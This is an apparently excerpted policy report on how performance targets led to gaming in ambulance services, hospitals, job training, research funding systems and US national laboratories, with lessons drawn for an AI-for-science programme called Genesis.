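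Staff in many trusts alleged this kind of reclassification, but the commission found hard evidence of it only once. In 2006, after whistle-blowers contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately and that some services had changed the urgency of calls after the event. In Wiltshire, control-room staff had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectorate had named that service as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier. Bevan and Hood use the term "audit hole" for the lack of any systematic check on the figures, and suggest that a government eager for good results had little reason to introduce one.

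Even accurate times would have been an imperfect guide to lives saved. The government justified the target with an estimate that it could save up to 1,800 heart attack patients a year. A Scottish study of cardiac arrests, which Bevan and Hamblin cite, estimated that survival would rise from 6% to 8% if ambulances came within eight minutes, and to 10% if they came within five. Speed does help, but the target wrongly implied that survival drops suddenly at eight minutes. Ambulance staff told inspectors that arriving in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if they saved the patient. The star ratings did not record how many patients' hearts ambulance crews had restarted, which might have shown whether the faster recorded times were helping patients.

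Other work may also have suffered. The number of trusts that met the standard for less urgent calls, which carried less weight in the ratings, fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04. In *Performance measurement and the UK emergency ambulance service* (Wankhade, 2011), managers at one large trust in northern England said they sacrificed staff training to meet response times. The study used 72 interviews, nearly all in a single organisation, so it shows how output distortion can happen but not how common it was.

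### The search for harm in emergency departments

Another target in England was that no patient should spend more than four hours in a hospital emergency department. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, although more people were using the departments.

Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, systematically tested whether this target led hospitals to put less effort into work it did not cover, or to make their waits appear shorter than they were. With data from all 155 hospital trusts, they found dramatic improvements between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, tested a related idea, that targets may work where people broadly agree that a service must improve. According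 to a seminar summary by OHE (2016), a British health-economics research body, their follow-up on waiting times found that the quality of care, as measured by deaths and readmissions, had not suffered.

However, Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the four hours would not start until staff were sure they could meet the limit. Others cancelled operations or brought in extra staff during the weeks when the government was measuring. Edwards and Black (2023) warn that just before the limit, hospitals can also move patients to other units, where they may wait longer for treatment.

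Both sets of findings could be right. Kelman and Friedman were looking for effects large enough to show up nationally, while the inspections that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in between 7% and 33% of organisations. If a large majority of hospitals improved honestly, the average would rise even while a minority cheated. NHS funding was also growing quickly, which made it easier to improve the measured work without cutting the rest.

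At one large hospital, managers met the waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and the true number was probably higher. These patients would not have appeared in the usual measures of quality, such as deaths and readmissions, but the hospital had recorded what happened on clinical incident forms.

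In surveys, the share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. Patients' memories are imperfect, but this suggests that waits did get shorter under the four-hour target. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96%, however, so the government's numbers probably made the service look better than it was.

### American job training

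The Job Training Partnership Act took effect in 1982, and its programme, unlike the English cases, was tested in a randomised experiment. It was the largest federal training programme in the United States, with more than 600 local centres serving mainly poor people. States rewarded the centres for the share of trainees in work when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and for the trainees' wages. A successful centre could receive up to 20 or 30% on top of its normal budget.

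A trainee's result counted when the centre formally recorded that the trainee had left, and centres had some choice about when to do this. Suppose 100 people have finished training, 58 of them have jobs, and the standard is 60%. If the centre holds back the records of four jobless trainees until next year, its rate becomes 58 out of 96, or 60.4%, and it earns the bonus. A centre already far above the standard has a reason to do the opposite and report all its failures now, so that they don't lower next year's rate.

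Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An empirical investigation of gaming responses to explicit performance incentives*, tested whether strategic reporting did any harm beyond making the statistics less accurate. They found that training agencies did report outcomes strategically to maximise their awards, and that doing so damaged the programme's true goal. Staff who spend time managing the figures have less time for trainees.

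The larger problem was that even honestly reported figures were a poor guide. The programme was meant to raise people's earnings above what they would otherwise have been. A trainee who finds a well-paid job might have found it anyway, while one who ends up in a worse job might have gained much more from the training. Training can also lead people to go on studying, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

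Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used the experiment to check the measures against the goal. At 16 centres, researchers had randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group barred from it for 18 months. The difference in later earnings between the groups gives the average gain. An experiment cannot measure the gain for any one person, so Heckman and colleagues divided the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as education, age and training centre. They then tested whether the subgroups that scored best on the short-term measures also had the largest earnings gains over 18 and 30 months.

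The evidence is strong that the official short-term measures were weak predictors of lasting gains, but much less strong that better results on them went with smaller gains. Of the 32 relationships that Heckman and colleagues estimated between such measures and gains, 20 were negative, including 15 of the 16 for women. The strongest relationship was negative, and in it the short-term measure explained only about 12% of the variation in gains between subgroups. Most of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Estimated gains for small subgroups are also noisy, which would make even a good measure look worse than it was. Of five earlier studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed, the most encouraging concerned a narrow programme that prepared fairly similar people for one occupation.

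Critics also feared that targets would lead job-training centres to "cream-skim", picking the people most likely to do well and turning away those who need help. Heckman and colleagues found signs of this for some groups, but estimated that it made little difference to the programme's overall efficiency. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers even favoured the most disadvantaged applicants, against their financial incentives. Koning and Heinrich (2013) similarly found that when the Netherlands moved to paying training providers entirely by results, providers gamed the system, but with little effect on outcomes. For the workers who were easiest to employ, the change increased the number who found jobs but not how long they kept them.

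Unusually, centres could not pay the bonus to their staff and had to spend it on the next group of trainees. In Heckman and colleagues' model, a centre that cares only about its trainees might still choose this year's group badly, because the bonus would let it help more people next year. A scientist who exaggerates a result to keep a good laboratory open is in a similar position.

### What carries over to research

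Targets for AI-for-science programmes also need precise definitions. Ambulance services disagreed about when to start the clock and which calls were urgent, even though a stopwatch can measure response times. Britain's 100-day drug target leaves even more room for such disputes because its start and finish are undefined.

The methods that exposed the ambulance services are harder to apply to Genesis. The spike was visible because each trust recorded many responses in the same unit. Genesis has only about nine projects for each challenge, and their results may have no common unit. A reviewer who suspected teams of exaggerating would have to examine the projects one by one, with enough expertise to understand them.

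Targets may also produce less real improvement in science than in ambulance services. LSE, summarising Bevan's research, concludes that targets with sanctions can work when they measure something important and are hard to manipulate. It gives ambulance response times as an example, although inspectors found evidence of manipulation there. But ambulance managers knew how to make the service faster. In Essex, new managers bought vehicles and changed staffing, and the service improved. A research director can hire people and buy equipment, but cannot guarantee a discovery by a deadline. Under the same pressure, the director may find it easier to choose a safer problem or overstate a modest result.

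The job-training researchers could test the short-term measures after 30 months because earnings were by then a reasonable sign of success. Research outcomes usually take far longer to appear, which makes these problems worse. Until those outcomes appear, an official could defend a weak indicator because nobody has been able to check it.

AI-for-science programmes also have no obvious counterpart to Scotland or the control group of job applicants, because Genesis covers the whole of the United States and other countries are starting AI programmes of their own at the same time. There are no patients to survey either. People who wait six hours in an emergency department know it, whatever the official figure. Scientists who try to use a programme's results can report that a material does not work, but nobody can report a discovery that the programme failed to make.

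## What happened when universities were paid by their research output?

Universities offer closer evidence about AI for science than ambulance services do, because governments measured research itself. Many governments now divide part of their university budget according to measured research results, which is called performance-based research funding. Some count papers, while others count citations (references from later papers) or rely on grades from expert reviewers.

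Most of these systems divide a fixed budget among universities. Suppose ten universities publish 1,000 papers each and split $100 million in proportion to their output, so that each paper brings in $10,000. If one university publishes 20% more, it receives about $11.8 million, and the extra money comes from the other nine. If all ten publish 20% more, each still receives $10 million, and each paper brings in only about $8,300. A university that doesn't keep up with the others loses money, even though the extra papers bring in no additional funding overall.

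The effect also depends on how universities distribute the money. Some university leaders receive a block grant and spend it as they see fit. Others copy the national formula when they divide the grant among departments, or pay authors directly. A scientist choosing next year's experiment will feel much more pressure when the university follows the formula or pays authors.

### Australia's price per paper

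In the mid-1990s Australia began to distribute some of its university research money by counting publications. A peer-reviewed paper earned as much in an obscure journal as in a famous one. Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, found that Australia's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of selected journals, had grown by 25% in a decade, although pressures on its universities gave reason to expect a decline. Meanwhile its rank for citation impact, or how often other scientists cite its average paper, had fallen from sixth among 11 rich countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler blamed a culture of evaluation in which both the government and universities handed out significant sums by publication count, with little attention to quality.

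The breakdown by journal seemed to support this. According to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*, Butler sorted journals into four groups by prestige. Between 1995 and 2000, the number of Australian academic papers doubled in the least prestigious group, rose by half in the next group, and rose by only 20% in the top two.

Whether that is bad news depends on what the government wants. A university that published 100 papers in each group in 1995 would publish 590 in all by 2000, with 200 and 150 in the two weaker groups and 120 in each of the two stronger ones. The share in the better half of journals falls from 50% to 41%, so the average paper looks worse, but the university also publishes 40 more papers in good journals. A government that wanted as many good papers as possible could be satisfied, unless the 150 extra weak papers took up time that scientists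 could have spent on better ones.

Timing is the weakest part of Butler's case. Australia fell from sixth place to tenth before the government began to pay for papers. Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science*, a summary of a book by Butler, also dates the loss in citations to the late 1980s. During the 1990s, Australia's share of papers rose from 2.2% to nearly 2.8%, and its citations kept pace but did not recover from the earlier loss.

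Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) repeated Butler's analysis with longer time series in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding*. They rejected the claim that impact had declined, and found little evidence for it even in a reconstruction of Butler's own data. In their account, Australia increased both its share of papers and their quality after the reforms, so its total impact grew greatly. Butler replied that the critics had misunderstood the Australian context. Diana Hicks, an American specialist in research policy, commented that it is difficult to identify the year in which a policy's effects should start to show. A scientist who responds to a formula in 1995 may not publish until 1997, and others need several more years to cite the paper, so moving the starting point by two years can change the result.

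Both sides accept that Australia's output rose. The rapid growth in lower-ranked journals fits a formula that rewarded all journals equally, but total impact could still have risen, as the example of the 590 papers shows. The evidence does not support the claim that the formula caused the fall in Australia's citation ranking. The critics' more optimistic claim is open to a similar objection, because Australian science may have improved for reasons unrelated to how the government paid for it.

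### Norway's two levels

In the mid-2000s, Norway adopted a formula meant to reward quality as well as quantity. According to *Responses to Output-Based Research Support Scheme in University College Dublin* (Ma, 2018), the education ministry designed it in consultation with the national association of higher education institutions. Academics sort journals and publishers into two levels, and the upper level may hold only about a fifth of each field's publications. An ordinary article earns one point and an upper-level article three.

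This reduces the advantage of easy papers but doesn't always remove it. When an ambitious paper earns three points and a modest one earns one, a research group that can write either one ambitious paper or three modest ones in a year earns the same either way. If the ambitious paper takes as long as five modest ones, the group earns two more points by writing the modest ones.

An official evaluation found that Norwegian research output rose under the formula while citation impact stayed roughly level. In 2016, Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch compared Norway with Australia and judged that the Norwegian model performed better. Van den Besselaar and Sandström argued in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) that the comparison's own evidence contradicted this conclusion. Norway is a mild test of paying for output, because the formula moved only around 2% of university budgets.

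### Cash for authors

Chinese universities paid authors directly. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, studied 168 policy documents from 100 universities and found that the average reward had been rising for ten years and that payments for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000.

At the top of that range, almost any submission is worth a try. A paper with a 1% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of $1,650, and submitting it may take an afternoon. The journal's editors and reviewers do most of the resulting work. In *Changing Incentives to Publish* (2011), Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan reported a matching pattern in manuscripts sent to the journal *Science* by scientists in 30 countries. Countries that introduced cash bonuses sent almost 50% more manuscripts, without a corresponding rise in the number accepted. Other things may have changed in those countries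 at the same time, but if their science had improved, acceptances should have risen too.

Smaller rewards can also change what a scientist works on. Times Higher Education's *Chinese scholars ‘win up to £127,000’ for papers in top journals* describes a professor from the same study who published 279 papers in one journal between 2004 and 2009 and won over half of all the rewards the university gave out. Quan and colleagues explain that the professor worked only on finding new crystal structures and always sent them to the same journal, because long-term projects would have brought fewer bonuses. The structures may all have been genuine, but the bonuses rewarded publishing as many results as possible.

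In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying cash for individual papers and to rely less on counts of indexed papers. Reviewers were to look at a small number of representative works. The effect is hard to judge because the instructions went to every university at once, just as the pandemic began, which left no obvious comparison group. Promotion committees could also keep favouring long publication lists after the cash payments ended. China's output of papers has kept growing, which could mean that the reform failed, that the bonuses had never caused much of the growth, or that larger research budgets outweighed the change.

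### Italy and its citations

After a university reform in 2010, Italian regulations of 2011 required candidates for professorships in most of the sciences to pass thresholds on their number of articles, citations and h-index. A scientist has an h-index of at least 5 if five of their papers have each received at least five citations.

A scientist can raise all three indicators at once by citing their own work. Suppose a scientist has five papers, cited 9, 7, 5, 4 and 4 times, which gives an h-index of 4. If they write a new paper that cites the last two, those two have five citations each and the h-index rises to 5. The new paper also adds one article and two citations to the scientist's totals. INET's *Exposing Citation Gaming and its Institutional Causes*, an announcement by the economics institute that funded the main study of the Italian case, stresses that the gaming appeared even though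 Italy used multiple indicators, as research-policy specialists recommend.

Gaming is hard to prove from a single reference, because scientists have good reasons to cite their own work and their colleagues'. In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) therefore calculated the "inwardness" of whole countries, meaning the share of a country's citations that come from papers with at least one author in that country. For example, if Italian papers receive 100,000 citations, of which 20,000 come from Italy, the country's inwardness is 20%. If Italian scientists then add 10,000 citations to one another's papers, inwardness rises to 27%. Italy's citation total rises by 10%, although it receives no more citations from abroad.

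The study covered the rich countries of the G10 from 2000 to 2016. Italy's trend diverged from the others in the years after the 2011 rules. Baccini and colleagues think the most likely cause is widespread strategic citation, with authors citing themselves and forming "citation clubs" whose members cite one another.

Inwardness can rise without gaming. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2020) explain in *How Bibliometrics Incentivize Self-Citation* that two papers count as coming from the same country if they have even one country in common. A paper by a French and an Italian scientist that cites Italian work therefore counts as an Italian self-citation, so more foreign collaboration could push the figure up. That explanation does not fit Italy well, because Italy collaborated abroad less than the other European countries in the study. The evidence for gaming is good at the national level,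 but it cannot show who did it or how many took part.

Italian officials judged the same period more favourably. A 2018 official report, quoted by Baccini and colleagues in Times Higher Education, credited the "sophisticated use of multiple indicators" with moving universities towards higher standards. Baccini and colleagues call the sharp rise in Italy's citation impact essentially a mirage. This illustrates Goodhart's observation that authorities who set a target have their own reasons to believe they have met it.

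### Britain's expert reviewers

The UK has relied on experts reading the work. Its Research Excellence Framework (REF), which replaced an older assessment in 2014, guides the distribution of about £2 billion a year. Under the current rules (REF 2029, 2025), 34 expert panels, one per subject area, rate research on four starred quality levels. Research outputs count for 55% of the result, case studies of benefits outside universities for 25%, and the institution's strategy and research environment for 20%.

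A university may submit only 2.5 outputs for each full-time researcher, so publishing more papers does not directly earn it more money. This limit matters more now that AI writing tools make papers easier to produce. But universities can still concentrate on getting better grades, and they have found ways to do this without doing better research.

Universities could choose which staff to submit, and Nicholas Stern, an economist who reviewed the system for the government in 2016, found that many left out researchers whose work might score badly. They did so largely to protect their reputations. England's funding formula gives four times as much weight to four-star work as to three-star work, and none to anything lower. A department of 20 researchers, of whom five do four-star work, ten do three-star work and five do two-star work, would therefore earn 5 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 30 units of money for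 its outputs, whether or not it submitted the last five people. But leaving them out would raise its average grade from 3.0 to 3.33, and league tables often use the average. The five left out may then find it harder to get promoted.

The other practice was hiring researchers just before the census date, which determined which university could claim them and their earlier publications. A university could hire someone for one day a week shortly before that date and claim four papers the person had written elsewhere. This raised the university's grade without producing any additional research.

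For the 2021 exercise, the funding bodies made universities submit everyone with significant responsibility for research, and the number of researchers submitted rose from about 52,000 to 76,000. This largely ended selective submission, but a university could still move a weaker researcher to a teaching-only contract. Bournemouth University's *Delay to the next Research Excellence Framework (REF) exercise* (2023) reported that the funding bodies had decided to separate the next exercise fully from individual staff, and had postponed it to 2029 partly because this required new data and new codes of practice.

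REF 2029 replaces the staff count on a single day with an average taken from official staff records. It also requires a "substantive link" between the university and the research. The university must have employed an author for at least 12 months, on at least a fifth of a full-time contract, when the work came out or while the author was doing it. For most papers, hiring the author after publication no longer earns credit. According to the guidance, this should encourage universities to hire people for their future work.

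Separating papers from individual researchers could also let a department build its whole submission on the work of a few top researchers. After a pause for revisions in 2025, the funding bodies brought back a recommended maximum of five outputs per researcher, according to Loughborough University's *REF 2029 Update*. Since the average is 2.5 outputs per researcher, half of a department's researchers could still supply everything its panel reads.

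The REF 2029 team published the final rules on 11 November 2026 (REF 2029, 2026). Universities must submit by 24 November 2028. The results will appear in December 2029 and affect funding from the 2030–31 academic year. The audit guidance is due only in spring 2027, after universities have spent years preparing, so some may have settled their procedures before they know what auditors will check.

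Reading so much research is expensive. Official estimates put the cost of the 2014 exercise at £246 million and the 2021 exercise at £471 million, mostly for university staff time. The 2021 cost is roughly 3% of the funding allocated using the results over seven years. Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, counts about 531 pages of guidance and expects any reduction in the burden to be marginal. A programme such as Genesis, with 297 projects, could afford expert reading much more easily than a whole university system.

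### Can AI do the reading?

AI models might make expert review cheaper, but the 2029 rules let panel members use them only for internal administration. Members may not upload submissions to an AI tool or use one to judge quality (Salmon, 2026, *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*). Catriona Firth of Research England, the funding body that manages the exercise, called it "not the place to experiment" because of the money at stake (Times Higher Education, 2026, *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment*). Firth expected acceptance by researchers and policymakers to be a bigger obstacle than the models' ability, which is improving quickly.

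The universities preparing submissions have more freedom. Research England commissioned the Centre for Higher Education Transformations' *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025), which found that the vast majority of academics opposed using AI in the assessment and that senior staff were generally more favourable, according to Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025). Some universities were already using AI tools in their preparations, and HEPI's *Generative AI and the REF* adds that most of this was happening quietly. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows staff to use AI for drafting and for modelling possible submissions but leaves all decisions on quality and selection to people.

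Even modelling the grades could affect them. The new rules allow universities to add a 300-word statement where an output's contribution is not evident. A department could ask an AI model to grade each statement as a panel member would, and rewrite the text until the grade went up. Some of this rewriting would make good research easier to understand, as the statements are meant to do, but some might only make ordinary research sound important. The panel would have to tell the difference without AI. James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute and Richard Watermeyer of the University of Bristol suggested at the December conference that the restrictions would become harder to sustain.

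### Volume, quality and choice of topic

| System | What it rewarded | Who received the reward | What shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, from the mid-1990s | Every peer-reviewed publication, equally | Universities, which often used the same count internally | More papers, especially in lower-ranked journals |
| Norway, from the mid-2000s | Publications, with three times the points for upper-level articles | Universities, for a small part of their budget | More papers, with citation impact roughly level |
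| China, until 2020 | Papers in indexed journals | Authors, in cash | Rising rewards, and at least one career built on quick results |
| Italy, from 2011 | Articles, citations and h-index above a threshold | Candidates for professorships | More citations among compatriots |
| UK, 2014 exercise | Expert grades for a limited number of outputs | Universities | Selective submission and late hiring |

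The strongest evidence is that the number of publications rose where governments paid for them. Researchers who disagree about nearly everything else in the Australian case agree on this. It is less certain how much of the rise came from the payments, since the number of papers was growing in most countries.

Quality is harder to judge, partly because the incentives can make the measures less reliable. Citations are the usual measure, and in Italy they became less trustworthy once careers depended on them. Expert grades have a similar problem. The share of British work that panels placed in the top category rose from 30% in 2014 to 41% in 2021. Research may have improved, but departments were also submitting 2.5 outputs per person instead of four and could choose their best. Panel members also knew that higher grades would help their own subject.

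How governments divide research money may matter less to quality than how much they spend. Sandström and Van den Besselaar calculate that differences in total funding account for nearly 70% of the variation between countries in highly cited research. The rest covers everything else, including how governments allocate core funding, academic freedom, and the balance between competitive grants and core funding. They conclude that spending more produces better science, though a correlation between countries can't establish that. Still, the figures give little reason to expect a new funding formula to transform a research system.

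There is much less evidence on choice of topic, although it bears most directly on whether targets distort a country's scientific priorities. Quan and colleagues picked an extreme example in the crystal-structure professor, and a single career cannot show how common such choices were. Publication databases make volume and citations easy to study, but they do not record the difficult projects that scientists considered and dropped. A scientist who has moved to an easier topic may look more productive.

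The British funding bodies have written rules to address the risk. REF 2029 makes an exception to the hiring rules for books and other long projects, because universities might otherwise stop investing in longer research. Each department must also explain how its submission represents the range of its research, including any area it leaves out. The panels will not score this explanation directly, but they will use it when they judge the department's strategy. The explanation covers only areas where the department is already active, so it would not reveal a subject that every department had avoided.

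Genesis could create the same pressure without paying for papers. Its first teams have nine months to produce results that might win them a much larger award. This gives a team a strong reason to choose a material likely to yield something by the deadline over a harder one that might take three years. The Department of Energy could look for this by asking applicants, before it chose the winners, which problems they had considered and rejected, and why.

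## How have mission agencies and national laboratories been judged?

Genesis has practical goals, such as cheaper nuclear power, so its closest precedents are other government programmes that had to deliver something specific. The United States has tried to measure such programmes for more than thirty years, and the Department of Energy has taken part throughout.

### Three rounds of federal targets

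The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 required every federal agency to write a multi-year strategic plan, an annual plan with measurable goals, and an annual report comparing results with those goals. If an agency could not put a goal into numbers, the Act let it describe a "minimally effective" programme and a "successful" one in words, with the agreement of the White House budget office. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, chose this option and asked committees of outside scientists which description its results matched.

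The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, considered how the law should apply to research in *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999). For applied research, they recommended checking each year whether a programme had passed milestones towards a stated practical result. For basic research, whose uses nobody can predict, they recommended that experts judge its quality, its relevance to the agency's mission, and whether the country was among the leaders in the field. They warned that judging basic research by short-term usefulness would damage it. Genesis includes both kinds of research. Milestones suit its challenge of building reactors faster, but there are no obvious ones for its challenge "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos".

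Setting a deadline for a discovery doesn't make it as predictable as an engineering task. In 1997 President Bill Clinton set a goal of developing an AIDS vaccine within ten years. The goal was clear and easy to check, but nobody knew how to make such a vaccine, and 2007 passed without one.

Agencies tended to report what they could count. The Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds basic research and runs large shared instruments such as X-ray sources, tracked whether many of these instruments ran for at least 90% of their scheduled hours. The measure is useful because visiting scientists need working machines, but a manager can meet the target by scheduling fewer hours. A machine that runs for 3,500 hours scores 87.5% if 4,000 were scheduled and 92% if 3,800 were. The measure also doesn't cover what the visitors found.

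In 2002 President George W. Bush's budget office introduced the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which asked about 25 questions on each programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Results made up half of the score. The office had rated about 1,000 programmes by 2008, and labelled those without acceptable measures or data "results not demonstrated". About half of the programmes had that label in the first year, and 17% had it by 2008. Much of this decline came from programmes agreeing on measures with the budget office, which is easier than getting better results.

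PART also asked programmes to show that they were becoming more efficient. This was difficult for the Environmental Protection Agency, whose research might take decades to improve anyone's health. A National Academies committee concluded in 2008 that nobody could validly measure the efficiency of research by its ultimate outcomes, because these come late and depend on many people outside the agency. It recommended applying efficiency measures to things that managers control, such as how quickly they process grants, and having expert panels judge the quality of the research.

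President Barack Obama's administration dropped PART. Under the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, agencies choose a small number of priority goals, put a senior official in charge of each, and review progress every quarter. The National Academies examined the subject again at Congress's request. Their report, *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014), found that existing metrics could not predict which research would bring benefits, and that measuring one part of the research system in isolation could mislead. It advised the government to maintain the conditions for good research, namely talented people, dependable funding and world-class basic science.

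### Did managers use the data?

Reporting is worth the time it takes only if somebody acts on the reports. Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu tested this in 2012 using surveys of federal managers from 2000 and 2007 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Managers who were more involved in the 1993 act's routines or in PART were not generally more likely to use performance data to run their programmes. The main exception was that they used the data more to refine the measures and goals themselves. Managers used the data more when their leaders were committed to results and when they met regularly to discuss it.

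These survey answers can show only that some habits go together, and managers may exaggerate how much they use data. Still, the pattern suggests that the annual report Genesis must send the President could improve each year without changing any project. Later work by Alexander Kroll and Moynihan was more encouraging about the 2010 act. Managers involved in its quarterly reviews, where somebody can ask why a number has changed, reported using data more.

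John Gilmour and David Lewis found that programmes with higher PART ratings tended to get larger increases in the President's budget request, mainly when the programmes were small or medium-sized. Congress paid less attention to the ratings, and in 2005 GAO urged the budget office to involve legislators earlier in choosing what to assess and how. Genesis has a similar problem, because its formal report goes to the White House while Congress decides the funding.

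### Grades for laboratories

Contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, and many of these contractors are universities or partnerships that include one. The department's Office of Science oversees ten of the laboratories and grades their contractors each year on eight goals. Three goals concern the science, including what the laboratory accomplished and how well it built and ran its facilities. The other five cover leadership, safety, business systems, buildings and security. Grades run from F to A+, with a top score of 4.3. A B+ means the laboratory met expectations.

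The contractor's science score sets the share of the available fee that it earns, and its operations score can only reduce that share. Suppose $10 million is available and a contractor scores 3.6 for science and 2.9 for operations. On the scale in the department's evaluation plans, the contractor earns 94% of the fee for science and loses 5% of that for operations, so it receives about $8.9 million. Excellent science therefore can't fully make up for neglected safety, which is a sensible protection against output distortion.

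The fee is usually less than 1% of an Office of Science laboratory's budget, so reputation and the chance of a longer contract probably matter more. The grades depend on the judgment of officials who fund the laboratory and want it to succeed. Most grades fall between B+ and A, which makes it hard to show that one laboratory has done much better than another.

GAO reported in 2019 that the department's evaluations contained less information about contractors' costs than about other parts of their performance, which made it hard to judge whether a laboratory had achieved its results economically. GAO has listed the department's management of contracts and projects as a high risk for waste and mismanagement since 1990, but in 2009 it narrowed the listing to the nuclear weapons and cleanup programmes after the Office of Science improved its record on major projects. Fixed budgets and completion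 dates seem to have helped the Office of Science, because outsiders could compare a finished building with its plan.

A 2012 break-in at the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee showed the danger of relying on self-assessment. Three peace activists cut through the fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The department's inspector general found that security equipment had been broken for months and that the contractor's own assurance system had not revealed the problems. Federal staff had relied too heavily on that system.

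### Ignition, defined in advance

The National Ignition Facility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had a much more precise goal, called ignition. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel until the atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. The department built it mainly to study nuclear weapons without test explosions. In 1997, the year construction began, a National Academies committee defined ignition as producing more fusion energy than the laser delivered to the target.

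Progress reports on the construction of the National Ignition Facility were misleading. In June 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson declared the project on budget and on schedule, and learned a few months later that it was neither. GAO blamed failures of management and oversight in a 2000 report. The laboratory finished the laser in 2009, years late and at roughly three times the original cost estimate.

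The laboratory then had until the end of September 2012 to achieve ignition, and it missed that target. Computer simulations had predicted success, but the best attempts released only a few kilojoules of fusion energy, while the laser delivered well over a thousand kilojoules. In December the department told Congress that it was too early to say whether the facility could ever reach ignition.

Over the next ten years, the laboratory could have claimed success sooner under several weaker definitions. In 2013 it produced more fusion energy than had reached the fuel, but only a small fraction of the laser energy reaches the fuel. In August 2021 a shot met a scientific test of ignition based on whether the fuel heats itself faster than it loses heat, but it released only about 70% of the energy the laser had delivered. A shot met the 1997 definition on 5 December 2022.

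| Shot | Fusion energy out (megajoules) | Energy in (megajoules) | Output divided by input |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013, counting energy that reached the fuel | 0.017 | About 0.01 | Above 1 |
| November 2013, counting laser energy | 0.017 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| August 2021, counting laser energy | 1.37 | 1.92 | 0.7 |
| December 2022, counting laser energy | 3.15 | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| December 2022, counting energy from the grid | 3.15 | About 300 | 0.01 |

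The last two rows describe the same event. Less than 1% of the electricity the laser uses reaches the target as light, so a shot that released 50% more energy than the laser light delivered still used about a hundred times more electricity than the fusion energy it released. Both ratios are correct. The laser ratio shows whether the fuel burned as physicists had hoped, while the grid ratio matters to anyone who wants a power station. Even the grid ratio understates the gap, because it leaves out the energy lost in turning heat into electricity. A station that converted 40% of its heat would need about 750 megajoules of fusion energy per shot just to run this laser, nearly 240 times what the 2022 shot released. The facility was built to run experiments, so its designers did not need an efficient laser.

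The fixed definition prevented the laboratory from claiming success in 2013 and let outsiders check the result in 2022, though it did not make ignition come sooner. By April 2025 the laboratory had released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy. Missing the 2012 deadline was a good reason to investigate, but a government that had closed the facility over it would have lost these results.

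### Exascale computing and the fixed baseline

An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion calculations per second. The usual test is Linpack, a benchmark that times how long a computer takes to solve a huge set of linear equations. Computers are ranked worldwide by their Linpack results. Frontier, a computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed the exascale mark on Linpack in May 2022.

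Linpack scores overstate how fast large computers run many scientific programs. Linpack's calculations make efficient use of data that the processors already hold, while many scientific programs spend much of their time fetching data from memory or from other parts of the machine. Frontier ran at a little over 1% of its Linpack speed on a benchmark designed to behave more like those programs.

The Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project, which began in 2016 and cost about $1.8 billion, had to prepare software that scientists could actually use on such machines. Its managers therefore also scored applications. They chose 11 programs in fields such as cosmology, earthquakes, cancer and nuclear reactors, and gave each a "figure of merit", a measure of how fast it did useful scientific work. The score was

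figure of merit on the exascale machine / figure of merit at the start of the project.

The target was 50. The leading machines at the start ran at about 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations per second, and 50 times that is one exaflop. A program that reached 50 had therefore sped up by about as much as the nominal speed of the hardware had. Suppose a program simulated 2 billion atoms per second at the start. To meet the target, it would need to simulate 100 billion per second on the new machine. If it simulated only 40 billion because it was always waiting for data, it would score 20 and miss the target, however well the computer did on Linpack.

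At least half of the 11 programs had to reach a score of 50. Some did much better. WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, scored about 500. Its baseline was an older program, Warp, running on an earlier machine, so the score combines gains from faster hardware, new software and better algorithms. It fairly measures what physicists could now do, but not how much the new computer alone had added. A team with a slow old program also had an easier target than one that had already tuned its code.

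The project reduced these problems by recording each starting performance before the new machines arrived, so that nobody could pick a slower comparison later, and by having outside experts review the results. Faster simulations are an output rather than a discovery, but they were what the project had set out to deliver.

### Old projects under a new name

Genesis has no comparable baseline for its results or its funding. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants Congress to fund the mission if its goals become clearer, reports that the original 26 challenges came largely from existing research at the national laboratories. The nuclear challenge builds on digital twins (computer models of real processes) at Idaho National Laboratory, and the electricity grid challenge builds on earlier modelling at a laboratory in Colorado.

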